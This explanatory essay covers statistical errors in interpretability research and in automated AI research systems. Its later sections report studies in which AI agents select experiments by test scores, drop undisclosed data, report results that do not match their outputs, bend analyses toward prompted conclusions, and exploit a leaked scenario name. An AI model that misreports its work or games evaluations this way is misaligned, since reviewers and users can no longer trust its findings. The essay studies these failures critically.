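Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a successful test as causal evidence without separately addressing the assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two, including the one by Makelov and colleagues, clearly separated the test result from the assumptions, and both were critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is across the field.

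Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again recorded no section dedicated to assumptions in any of them. But the coders had only each paper's title, abstract and basic publication details. An abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one, so this adds little to the first audit. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that treated a successful test as causal evidence, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

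The coders often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and between 0.43 and 0.56 on the other questions. Lin and Liu suggest that the low figure partly reflects how vaguely papers state their assumptions. Unclear coding rules or too little information in the abstracts could also explain it.

### How strongly researchers word their claims

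The pilot study by Joshi and colleagues examined wording instead of assumptions. For each of 186 claims in 50 papers, they compared the level of Pearl's hierarchy that the method could support with the level that the wording implied. A probe supports a claim about association, for example, while "the model encodes X" implies a counterfactual claim. They scored the difference as

gap = max(0, level of the claim − level of the method)

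Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% were stronger than their evidence supported (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). Most of these were one level too strong, typically because a paper used patching to find a circuit and then called it "the circuit", which implies there is no other. About 12% were two levels too strong. The rate of overclaiming was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

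The result depends on how literally one takes such phrases. "The circuit" may just mean the circuit the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional wording like this, the rate fell to 47.0%. They also coded "may encode" as "encodes", although their notes recorded an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims with a gap.

Language models did most of the coding. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and classified them first, and the researchers then compared classifications from seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5. The models' agreement on how strongly the claims were worded was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, just below the 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance as substantial. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the models were right, because they learned from much of the same text and may share the same biases. Of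 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction.

Joshi and colleagues warn against using the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are unreliable. The rate measures how a reader could interpret a paper's wording, not whether the result is correct or what the researchers meant. One paper in the sample claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm that a network had learned. Its methods could not establish that much, but several other groups have since replicated its findings.

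## What goes wrong when the metric is chosen after the results are seen?

A reader can compare a paper's wording with its methods, but usually can't tell how many metrics the researchers tried before they settled on one. The invented group's r = 0.85 would look the same in print after any of these practices:

- The group computes 20 metrics on its eight runs and reports the one that correlates best with accuracy.
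- The group starts with a single metric, but changes the layer, threshold, normalization or subset of images until S correlates with accuracy.
- The group finds the correlation, thinks of alignment as an explanation, and writes as if it had set out to test alignment.

In *HARKing*, Kerr (1998) coined the term "hypothesizing after the results are known" (HARKing) for presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) describes HARKing as a recurrent trend in the field and lists suppressing a hypothesis as another form of it. A research group would do this if it had predicted that a metric other than the one it reported would matter, and left out the prediction once it failed.

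Searching and adjusting make it more likely that a correlation arises by chance. HARKing hides the search from readers.

### Twenty metrics and eight runs

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real association. For a correlation over n independent runs, researchers usually calculate it from

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With eight runs, p falls below 0.05 when t is above 2.45 or below −2.45, which means r must be above about 0.71 or below about −0.71. A metric unrelated to accuracy has a 5% chance of passing this test. If the group tries 20 independent metrics of this kind, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

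The group's r of 0.85 has a p-value of about 0.0077 if S was the only metric it tried. If S was the best of 20 metrics, the chance of finding a correlation that strong is 1 − 0.9923²⁰, or about 14%.

Metrics computed from the same activations are rarely independent, and this usually lowers the risk. Compare some searches in which no metric has any real association with accuracy:

| What the group tries | Chance that at least one metric passes |
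|---|---|
| One metric | 5% |
| 20 near copies of one metric | about 5% |
| Four unrelated metrics, each in five near copies | about 19% |
| 20 independent metrics | 64% |

The risk also depends on when the group gives up. Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, models a researcher who tries up to m analyses in turn and stops at the first significant one. After each failure, the researcher publishes the null result with probability q and otherwise continues. With independent tests at level α, the chance of publishing a false positive is

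α × (1 − sᵐ)/(1 − s), where s = (1 − α)(1 − q)

Setting q to 0 gives the 64% again. If the group is as likely to publish a failure as to try another metric, the figure is only 9.5%.

### Eight runs that are not eight observations

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but the invented runs come in two sets of four, and the runs within each set share a training method. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the error of treating related observations, such as several measurements of one animal, as independent. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of papers made this error, and another 36% may have made it but gave too little information to tell.

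In the invented runs, 90% of the variance in accuracy lies between the two methods. A metric that is uncorrelated with accuracy within each method will still pass the 0.71 threshold if switching methods shifts its average by more than about 2.2 within-group standard deviations in either direction, and S shifts by four. A new training method can easily change many properties of a network enough to pass, so most of the group's 20 metrics might pass, not just one.

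Averaging the runs for each method leaves two points, which a straight line always fits perfectly. The group would need more methods to test whether S tracks accuracy across methods. It could use the within-group correlation, which is zero here, to test whether S tracks accuracy among runs of the same method.

### How far can one metric bend?

A group that never switches metrics can still try many versions of one. S has 72 versions if it can be computed at any of 12 layers, with three ways of normalizing the activations and two sets of images. Zhang and colleagues made a choice of this kind when they plotted Rényi sharpness at the value of α that gave the highest correlation.

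Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices can affect a conclusion in interpretability. In the task, described in the previous section, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name. Mahale searched for the circuit responsible using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers mattered most and how many components were involved.

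Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behavior to early layers (41.1% of combinations), and the second most common to late layers (28.5%). Holding the metric used to evaluate circuits constant reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the layers identified, the disagreement was 27.1%.

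Circuits of a given size agreed more often than random ones, so they contained information. The study covers one model and one task, and it doesn't show that anyone picks settings to get a preferred answer. But a researcher who preferred early or late layers could find published settings to support either.

### Forking paths with only one test

Researchers often reply that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this doesn't solve the problem if they would have run a different analysis on different data. They write y for the data, T for the test and φ for all the choices about how to carry it out, and distinguish these procedures:

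| Procedure | Notation |
|---|---|
| Fix the choices in advance | T(y; φ) |
| Run one test, with choices that depend on the data | T(y; φ(y)) |
| Run many tests and report the best | T(y; φ_best(y)) |

Gelman and Loken believe that researchers typically run a single test but let the data shape it. Researchers tend to hear this as an accusation of running many tests, and they defend themselves as if they had fixed everything in advance.

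Suppose the invented group plots accuracy against S for an early layer and a late one, then tests only the layer with the clearer trend at the 5% level. If the two scores are independent of each other and unrelated to accuracy, the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. This is the same as if the group had tested both layers and reported the better result.

Researchers can choose a metric after seeing the results without feeling that they searched for one that worked. Gelman and Loken discuss two psychology studies from 2013 on how women's behavior changes over the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6–14 with all other days and found that women near peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and found opposite effects on the votes of single and married women. Both choices of days are defensible, and either study could have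 used the other's without seeming to depart from its theory.

They also cite a point by Humphreys and colleagues that applies to diagnostic metrics. A researcher with several reasonable measures makes a mistake by drawing conclusions only from the one with a significant result, even though the researcher may be right that it is probably the least noisy.

Gelman and Loken point out that a p-value describes how often a fixed procedure would give such a result by chance, so it loses its meaning if we ignore what the researchers would have done with other data. They are still sympathetic to the view that a paper should report what the researchers found, regardless of those hypothetical analyses.

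### Selecting and testing on the same data

Neuroscientists have a similar problem. A brain scan records activity in around 100,000 small volumes, called voxels, and researchers usually analyze only some of them closely. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warned against using the same data to select voxels and to test them. The analysis is circular, also called "double dipping", if the selection makes the tested result more likely even when there is no real effect.

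To demonstrate it, they tried to predict from brain activity which of two tasks a person was doing. They used all the scanning runs to select voxels whose activity differed between conditions, and only then split the runs, training a classifier on the odd-numbered ones and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier was more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. It did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

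Selecting voxels without using the test runs reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. In the real data, the classifier could no longer identify the task, so the circular analysis had created that finding. The classifier could still identify the type of object the person was looking at about 75% of the time, but the circular analysis had exaggerated this accuracy.

A machine learning group would make the same error if it used all its runs to choose the best layer for S and then reported the correlation on a "held-out" half, because the runs in that half had already influenced the choice of layer.

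Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%) of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, since some distortions may have been small or irrelevant to those claims. Researchers can make this error unintentionally. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers alternating between preliminary plots and preliminary tests for months, until they lose track of which came first.

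Dividing the data into groups after seeing it can cause the same problem. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) gives the example of researchers who find no overall effect on a set of neurons, then split them by how active they were at the start. Activity then seems to rise in the less active neurons and fall in the more active ones. Chance alone can produce this pattern, because unusually low or high measurements tend to be closer to average the next time. Researchers who sorted benchmarks by baseline accuracy could wrongly conclude, for the same reason, that their method helps most where the baseline is weak.

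### Why a fitted metric cannot fail

Suppose the invented group builds S as a weighted sum of several quantities and chooses the weights that best fit the accuracies of its runs. If k quantities are unrelated to accuracy, fitting them to n runs still gives an average R² of k/(n − 1). With three quantities and eight runs, the average is 3/7, or about 0.43. With seven quantities and eight runs, the fit is perfect whatever the accuracies are.

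A correlation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Pollanen measures this support by dividing the chance of a significant result when there is a real effect by the chance when there isn't. For a single test with 80% power (the chance of detecting a real effect) and a 5% false-positive rate, the ratio is 16. If the hypothesis had a 10% chance of being true beforehand, a significant result raises that chance to 64%.

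For a search through 20 independent metrics, the ratio is at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, even if the search never misses a real association. A significant result then raises the 10% only to about 15%. If the group keeps adjusting S until S fits, the group will report a correlation whether or not alignment matters, so the ratio is 1 and the correlation provides no evidence.

A prediction about new runs can fail. Suppose the group fixes the formula for S, predicts a positive correlation and trains eight more independent networks. If S is unrelated to accuracy, the chance of a correlation above 0.71 is 2.5%. The chance that a search through 20 useless metrics finds a statistically significant correlation and that the chosen metric then passes this test is 0.64 × 0.025, or 1.6%.

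Gelman and Loken describe a case in which a replication changed the conclusion. Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large, statistically significant relationship between political attitudes and a perceptual judgment. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a large new sample with a fixed analysis. By their estimate, the second study had more than a 99% chance of detecting the effect, but its p-value was 0.59.

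New random seeds test whether the correlation was an accident of the original runs. New tasks and models also test whether it depends on the original setting. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) studied prompts that an automatic search had selected to improve a language model's accuracy on the groups of examples it handled worst. Four prompts gave significant gains on the initially worst group with Gemma 3 12B, the model used in the search. None gave a significant gain with either of two other models, and two significantly reduced accuracy with at least one of them. Luck in the original selection would explain why the gains shrank, but not why some became significant losses. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the search had fitted the prompts to one model's errors.

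### What replication leaves in place

Replication on new data protects against chance findings but does not remove confounding. If the invented group trains eight new networks in the same way, it will tend to find a correlation of about 0.85 again, whether S raises accuracy or the method raises both S and accuracy.

More data can make a false causal claim look stronger. Suppose a metric has no effect on accuracy, but a confounder produces a correlation of 0.3 between them. The correlation will be statistically significant in about 25% of studies with 20 independent runs, 86% of those with 100 runs and nearly all of those with 400. Pollanen proves that if confounding persists as the sample grows, the false-positive rate for the causal claim can approach 100%. Registering the analysis in advance doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't remove the confounding.

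### The case for looking first

Researchers often find useful measures only after studying results that surprised them. They developed adaptive sharpness after discovering that raw sharpness could change while a network's predictions stayed the same. This was a good reason to revise the measure, and it didn't depend on how well the new version correlated with accuracy. Adaptive sharpness could therefore fail later tests, and it did fail tests on newer networks.

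Gelman and Loken say that they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance. Kerr also concedes that weighing the costs of HARKing against its benefits is complex. Rubin goes further in *The Costs of HARKing* (2022), arguing that the twelve costs Kerr proposed either are misconceived or lack evidence. In *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020), Rubin argues that readers can recognize poor theorizing without knowing when the researcher thought of it. Researchers can also say openly that a hypothesis came after the results.

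Rubin is right that the date of an idea has no bearing on whether it is true. If the invented group had a good theoretical argument that alignment improves accuracy, the argument would be equally good before or after the experiment. But readers can't assess the group's p-value without knowing how many other metrics the group tried or would have tried. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) quotes Kerr's warning that HARKing "translates Type 1 errors into theory", where a Type 1 error is a false positive.

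Pressure to confirm a prediction can also lead to worse behavior than HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes two hypothetical researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect one training technique to outperform its rivals. On the first three datasets, a rival does better. Ann publishes that result as if she had expected it, while Bob keeps looking for datasets until his preferred technique does better. The paper recommends letting researchers reclassify a confirmatory study as exploratory, so Ann could publish the same result honestly.

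### Safeguards and their limits

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, data and analysis before seeing the results. For S, the record would include the exact formula, the layer, the predicted sign, the number of runs and the result that would count as failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an interpretability paper whose numerical thresholds were set before the analysis, reports that three of its most useful results came from clear failures to meet them.

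Marchenko and Somov registered 18 predictions for their follow-up studies. Five held, nine failed and four partly held. One prediction was that the best gain would stay within a noise limit of 3.1 points. The gain was 3.4, so they counted the prediction as a failure, although recalculating the limit after seeing the results would have made it a success.

A vague plan gives little protection because readers can't properly check the paper against it, as *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out. Registration also proves less when the data already exist, because anyone can test several versions of a metric on a public model, choose the best one and register it afterward.

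Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the analysis and then running it on the first suitable model released afterward (*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*). They tested this on two tasks in which language models labeled data that contained no real effect. Some prompts and settings produced a false effect anyway, but it disappeared with the next model in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other. In their own preregistered test, it disappeared in six of seven cases. One of those six only moved from 53% to 52%, with the cutoff at 53%, so the protection may be weaker than the count suggests. Waiting for a newer model without preregistering would not be enough, since four of the six later models still gave a false effect under at least one setting.

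Researchers can also hold out whole model families when they design a metric. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026), which studies models trained on their own output, withheld one of three families at a time and chose its features using only the other two. It labels this analysis post hoc because its researchers had already inspected all three families. The number of families limits what such a test can detect. In simulations for *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (2026), the chance of detecting a moderate improvement in prediction was 51% with eight families and 74% with twelve, and more runs per family could not substitute for more families. A confounder such as model size can also affect every family in the same way, including the one held out.

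A correction for multiple tests makes the threshold stricter. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 20 metrics and eight independent runs, the threshold for r rises from 0.71 to about 0.90, so the group's correlation of 0.85 is no longer significant. The group will also miss more real associations. If the true correlation were 0.85, the chance of detecting it would fall from more than 80% to less than 40%.

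The Bonferroni correction is too strict when the metrics are nearly identical. Marchenko and Somov allowed for this kind of overlap by repeatedly resampling the test examples, using the same sample for every prompt. They subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gains, so that these averaged about zero, and recorded the largest remaining gain in each sample. On one benchmark, the best of 36 prompts had gained 1.9 points, but chance alone gave the best prompt an average gain of 2.7. The same method would work for 20 correlated metrics if the group resampled independent runs, though eight runs would be too few for a reliable answer.

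Every correction needs an honest count of the metrics the group tried, and an AI agent can try far more than 20. Reporting them all lets readers see whether S stands out or most of the metrics pass, as they might if the method shifts everything at once. But Thomas and colleagues note that researchers still choose which alternatives to run and report, so agreement among those alternatives doesn't limit the error across all the analyses they could have run. Even a complete list would leave out the metrics the group would have tried if S had failed.

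## What happens when AI systems design the metrics and write the papers?

Suppose the invented group gives its eight runs to an automated research system, which consists of one or more AI agents that plan experiments, run them and write up the results. The group asks why the new method works. The system computes several hundred metrics from the saved networks, finds that S has a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy, and writes a paper claiming that the method works by increasing alignment.

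People also mistake a correlation with accuracy for a causal explanation, but automation makes this mistake easier. Trying another metric takes almost no effort. The AI system usually has the results before it writes the explanation, so it can write one to fit any results. Reviewers often see only the finished paper, which may not mention the metrics that failed.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou had AI agents fit 100 statistical models to a dataset and report one of them. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues produced complete computer science papers for about $9 each.

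At least one accepted paper already relies on metrics that an AI system defined. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI models take a machine learning project from idea to paper. Three failed. In the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the experiments and defined the metrics, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote the code and the paper. The resulting paper argued that stronger safety training can cause one method to fail at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around that training. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it. One AI reviewer praised it for "providing mechanistic understanding of why it fails".

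The praise may be deserved, and Trehan and Chopra do not say the paper mistakes a correlation for a mechanism. But they had to tone down overoptimistic claims about the results in the drafts. Other studies test separate parts of the process, such as how agents choose what to report and whether they can tell a cause from a correlation.

### Choosing experiments by their test results

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They invented a task, classifying sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that the underlying language models could not have seen it in training.

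Both systems compare several candidate experiments and build on the one they rate highest. They should make this choice using training and validation results, and keep the test results for a final check. To see whether they did, Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result. They changed nothing else. These are the shares of 200 trials in which each system chose the best or worst candidate, as ranked by training and validation:

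| System | Candidate | Original test scores (%) | Reversed test scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best | 78.5 | 43.5 |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst | 0.0 | 49.0 |

About half the time, The AI Scientist v2 preferred a candidate that did badly in both training and validation. A very low test score could be a sensible reason to distrust a candidate, but it is not a good reason to prefer one that did badly on both. A system that chose diagnostic metrics the same way would report whichever one happened to correlate best with accuracy.

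Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems would report whichever performance metric made their results look better. They supplied two new versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colors. Both versions suited the task equally well, but they corrupted some of the test labels so that one version gave lower scores than the other.

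They found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but the systems' choices were arbitrary. When the prompt listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, whether it was the higher or the lower of the two. When the color metric came first, it usually reported both. It left out the color metric in three of the ten runs where that metric was lower and in none of the ten where it was higher, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs and instead used others, such as the training loss or metrics it had devised itself.

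An arbitrary metric is less misleading than one chosen to make the method look good, because an arbitrary choice does not consistently favor one conclusion. But readers will give an arbitrary metric too much weight if they assume that someone had a good reason for choosing it.

Both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or synthetic dataset, and their papers did not always disclose this. In three runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% test accuracy on a task where label errors should have limited accuracy to about 70% or 80%. Both systems date from 2025, and The AI Scientist v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini to write its code, so newer systems may behave differently.

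### Searching when there is nothing to find

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured how often a search by an AI model produces a false positive. They took real records from sources such as Amazon reviews and randomly labeled each person or item as treated or untreated. The treatment did nothing, so any significant effect was a false positive.

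Eleven language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and versions of Gemma 4, each analyzed 240 of these experiments. A model had ten rounds to choose which pre-treatment variables to adjust for, such as how many reviews a customer had written. After each round it received the estimated effect and the p-value. It then reported to a product team whether the effect was significant.

When the models searched using the complete data, they reported a false positive in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model, compared with an expected 5%. He and colleagues then divided the data into ten batches and made each model fix its analysis of a batch before seeing that batch's results. The models could still use earlier batches to improve later analyses. This reduced the false positive rate to between 5.4% and 7.9%.

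To check that the timing was responsible, the researchers took the analyses the models had proposed under this rule, reran them on the complete data and reported the most significant one. The false-positive rate returned to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

The models' first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, had a false-positive rate of 7.5%. Searching raised the rate to 11.1%, a smaller increase than a comparison with 5% suggests. Ten independent tests would have produced at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The rate here was much lower, probably because adjusting the same randomized comparison for different background facts gives similar results. Metrics that measure different properties of a network would vary more, so searching through them could produce many more false positives.

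Choosing the analysis in advance would not rule out confounding in the invented group's data, because nobody assigned S. Random assignment of the treatment allowed He and colleagues to interpret their estimates causally.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data

An agent's analysis can also drift toward the answer its prompt leads it to expect. Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each prompt stated a belief in one short paragraph, then told the agent to analyze the data rigorously. The agents ran on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Each fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 to report.

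Agents tended to report that immigration increased support for welfare when given a pro-immigration prompt, and the opposite when given an anti-immigration prompt. The gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who analyzed the same data. A smaller gap remained even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relationship with attitudes to welfare.

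The two groups of agents got almost the same results in the first round. Their estimates diverged as they saw more results and decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which model to report.

In one example, two agents found nearly identical negative estimates using a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated this as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were confounding the estimate and decided to control for them. That concern was reasonable, but an agent that looks for confounders only when a result conflicts with its prompt will produce biased conclusions, even if every adjustment it makes is defensible.

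Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same immigration question as Miao and colleagues and got a different result. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 twenty times each. Adding an anti-immigration view to the prompt changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. The newer models may be less affected by such prompts. The studies also differed in what they measured, since Miao and colleagues looked at the single result each agent chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues looked at all the estimates from each run.

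When a more direct prompt told one of the agents, Claude Code, to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. The estimates barely changed, but the agent left out the rule for turning them into a conclusion, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant.

Someone who checked only the calculations would miss this problem. The invented group's correlation would still be 0.85, but the paper would say that alignment explains the gain, not just that the two are correlated. Human researchers also interpret similar results differently. Among the 73 teams that originally studied the immigration question, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis accounted for only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

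Automated analysis can also help readers check a result. Miao and colleagues propose using agents to run many plausible analyses of a dataset and report how extreme the published result is among them. When they applied this to the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. An agent could similarly test every version of S, which would show whether the reported correlation depended on an unusual choice of layer or normalization.

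### Can agents tell a cause from a correlation?

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which an agent designs drones. The agent decides how strongly to protect each of seven components and sends out small batches to see how they perform, using up to 200 drones in ten deployments. It then submits a final design, which the game tests on 1,000 drones, and writes a report explaining its choices.

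In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off a signal that helps enemies find the drone. Suppose 80 of 100 drones with damaged antennas return, and 40 of 100 drones with working ones. Two-thirds of the returning drones then have damaged antennas. An agent that examines only those drones might conclude that antennas need more protection. If it protected the antennas so well that none broke, the survival rate would fall from 60% to 40%.

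The other family contains a hidden confounder. Drones that fly low fail more often, but only because electromagnetic interference happens to be stronger where they fly low. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), an article from the university that led the project, compares this to a mistake William Farr made in 1850s London. Farr noticed that fewer people died of cholera on higher ground and concluded that altitude protected them, but contaminated water lower down was causing the deaths.

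Chen and colleagues tested 30 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate, at 68.0%. Random designs averaged 52%, and the best possible designs would have achieved 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. More reasoning did not reliably help; GPT-5.5, for example, scored 66.8% at its standard setting and 65.4% at its highest.

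The agents' explanations were worse than their designs. Language models graded the reports on whether they identified the true mechanism and avoided the misleading correlation. The paper reports that 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning, although its figures for the individual criteria imply 8% to 13%. The graders agreed only moderately on these criteria, but even the higher figure is low. Only two attempts in the scenarios with hidden interference came close to the best possible survival rate, and both reached a good design by trial and error and scored zero for causal reasoning.

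This test is fairly favorable to the agents in one respect, because they could set the strength of each component directly. A researcher who wants to change S must find a way to do so without changing anything else.

Chen and colleagues also compared each agent's survival rate during exploration with the rate for its final design. Among attempts that reached 75% to 85% during exploration, those with good causal explanations improved by 3.0 points on average, while the rest fell by 4.5. The researchers conclude that causal reasoning "protects against" relying too heavily on small samples. But the score for causal reasoning is itself a diagnostic metric, and nobody intervened on it. Stronger models or easier scenarios could have produced both the better explanations and the more reliable designs.

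A high survival rate could also come from a leak. In an early version of the game, some agents discovered the scenario's hidden name, which revealed the trap. One agent inferred from the name that conditions would change before the final test. On the trials where agents' reports repeated the name, survival was 18.5 points higher on average than after the researchers fixed the leak. The main results come from the fixed version.

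### What reviewers can see

Zhang and colleagues had the agents Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (Kimi K2.5) write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave those by Claude Code an average score of 5.45 out of 10. Its averages for human submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, were 5.34 for rejected papers and 5.59 for accepted ones.

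That comparison is less impressive than it seems, because the automated reviewer could barely distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones. It scored the two groups 0.25 points apart, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points apart.

Zhang and colleagues then had the three agents review every paper with access to its code and logs. Average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.86 for Kimi Code and 0.42 for Codex. The two rounds used different reviewers, so part of the fall may reflect stricter scoring. The researchers' own inspection is more informative. They found that reported results did not match the experimental outputs in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. They judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

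Luo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing the same reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the paper alone and with the logs and code as well. Its task was to detect whether a project contained a particular flaw, such as choosing experiments by their test results. Half of the projects did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reviewer was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% with the logs and code, though even then it wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the flaw. Luo and colleagues had inserted some of the flaws by hand, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

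They recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated papers. For a paper about S, the logs could show how many other metrics the system had tried. But these records are often incomplete. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, built a tool to check agents' reports against their code, but could audit only 96 of 188 projects from one automated research system. Of the rest, 79 lacked necessary data or model files, ten lacked code and three lacked a report.

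Even complete records would not rule out confounding, but expert reviewers can look for it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus credits for running experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They called the choice of data and experiments unprincipled and said the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

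The agents had also asked AI reviewers for feedback during the work, and these reviewers raised many of the same objections. The agents usually added caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the experiments. In a paper about S, the equivalent would be to add "correlation does not imply causation" to the limitations section and leave the title unchanged.

A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. However, the study covered only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) avoided subjective reviews by scoring agents on how well their methods performed. An agent using GPT-5 beat the existing methods in only one of 15 runs, and its problems included overconfidence in weak hypotheses.

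Careful review is also becoming harder to get. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions in 2024 and 801 in 2026. An AI-text detector flagged 17% of the 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated. Among 24 papers that appeared heavily AI-generated and had received both human and apparently AI-generated reviews, scores in the apparently AI-generated reviews were 1.38 points higher on average. The detector analyzes only writing style, so it can't establish who designed the metrics or ran the experiments.

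### Systems that flag doubtful causal claims

AI systems can also help find weak causal arguments. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) describes one such system, ARA. An agent running GPT-5.2 proposes a causal analysis plan, and a second agent looks for assumptions that might fail. Claude Opus 4.6 then writes the analysis code.

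Before using the code on real data, ARA tests it on synthetic data. One dataset has a known effect and satisfies the plan's assumptions, and up to three others violate an assumption. The code is supposed to recover the effect in the first dataset and detect the violations in the others. ARA repeats the process until the code passes, up to a limit of 12 attempts.

Girshovitz and colleagues tested ARA on 33 published research questions, each in a precise version and a vague one. They compared it with Claude Opus 4.6 writing a single script without any of these checks. ARA's estimates were closer to the published ones for the precise questions, with an average error of 30% compared with 39% for the script, but further away for the vague ones. ARA never reported a clear effect in the wrong direction and the script did so once in 66 attempts, which is too few errors to establish a difference.

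ARA more often reported that it could not support a causal conclusion. It sometimes described a result as an association, or reported that the data lacked a variable the analysis needed. A system that did this for the invented group would report the correlation between S and accuracy and note that nobody had changed S independently of the training method.

ARA also failed more often than the simple script. It gave no confidence interval for 11 of the precise questions and 13 of the vague ones, compared with 7 and 5 for the script. In 20 of these 24 cases, ARA's code had produced no usable summary. Girshovitz and colleagues attribute some of the missing results to legitimate concerns about the data, but they say experts still need to review ARA's warnings, so it is unclear how many were justified.

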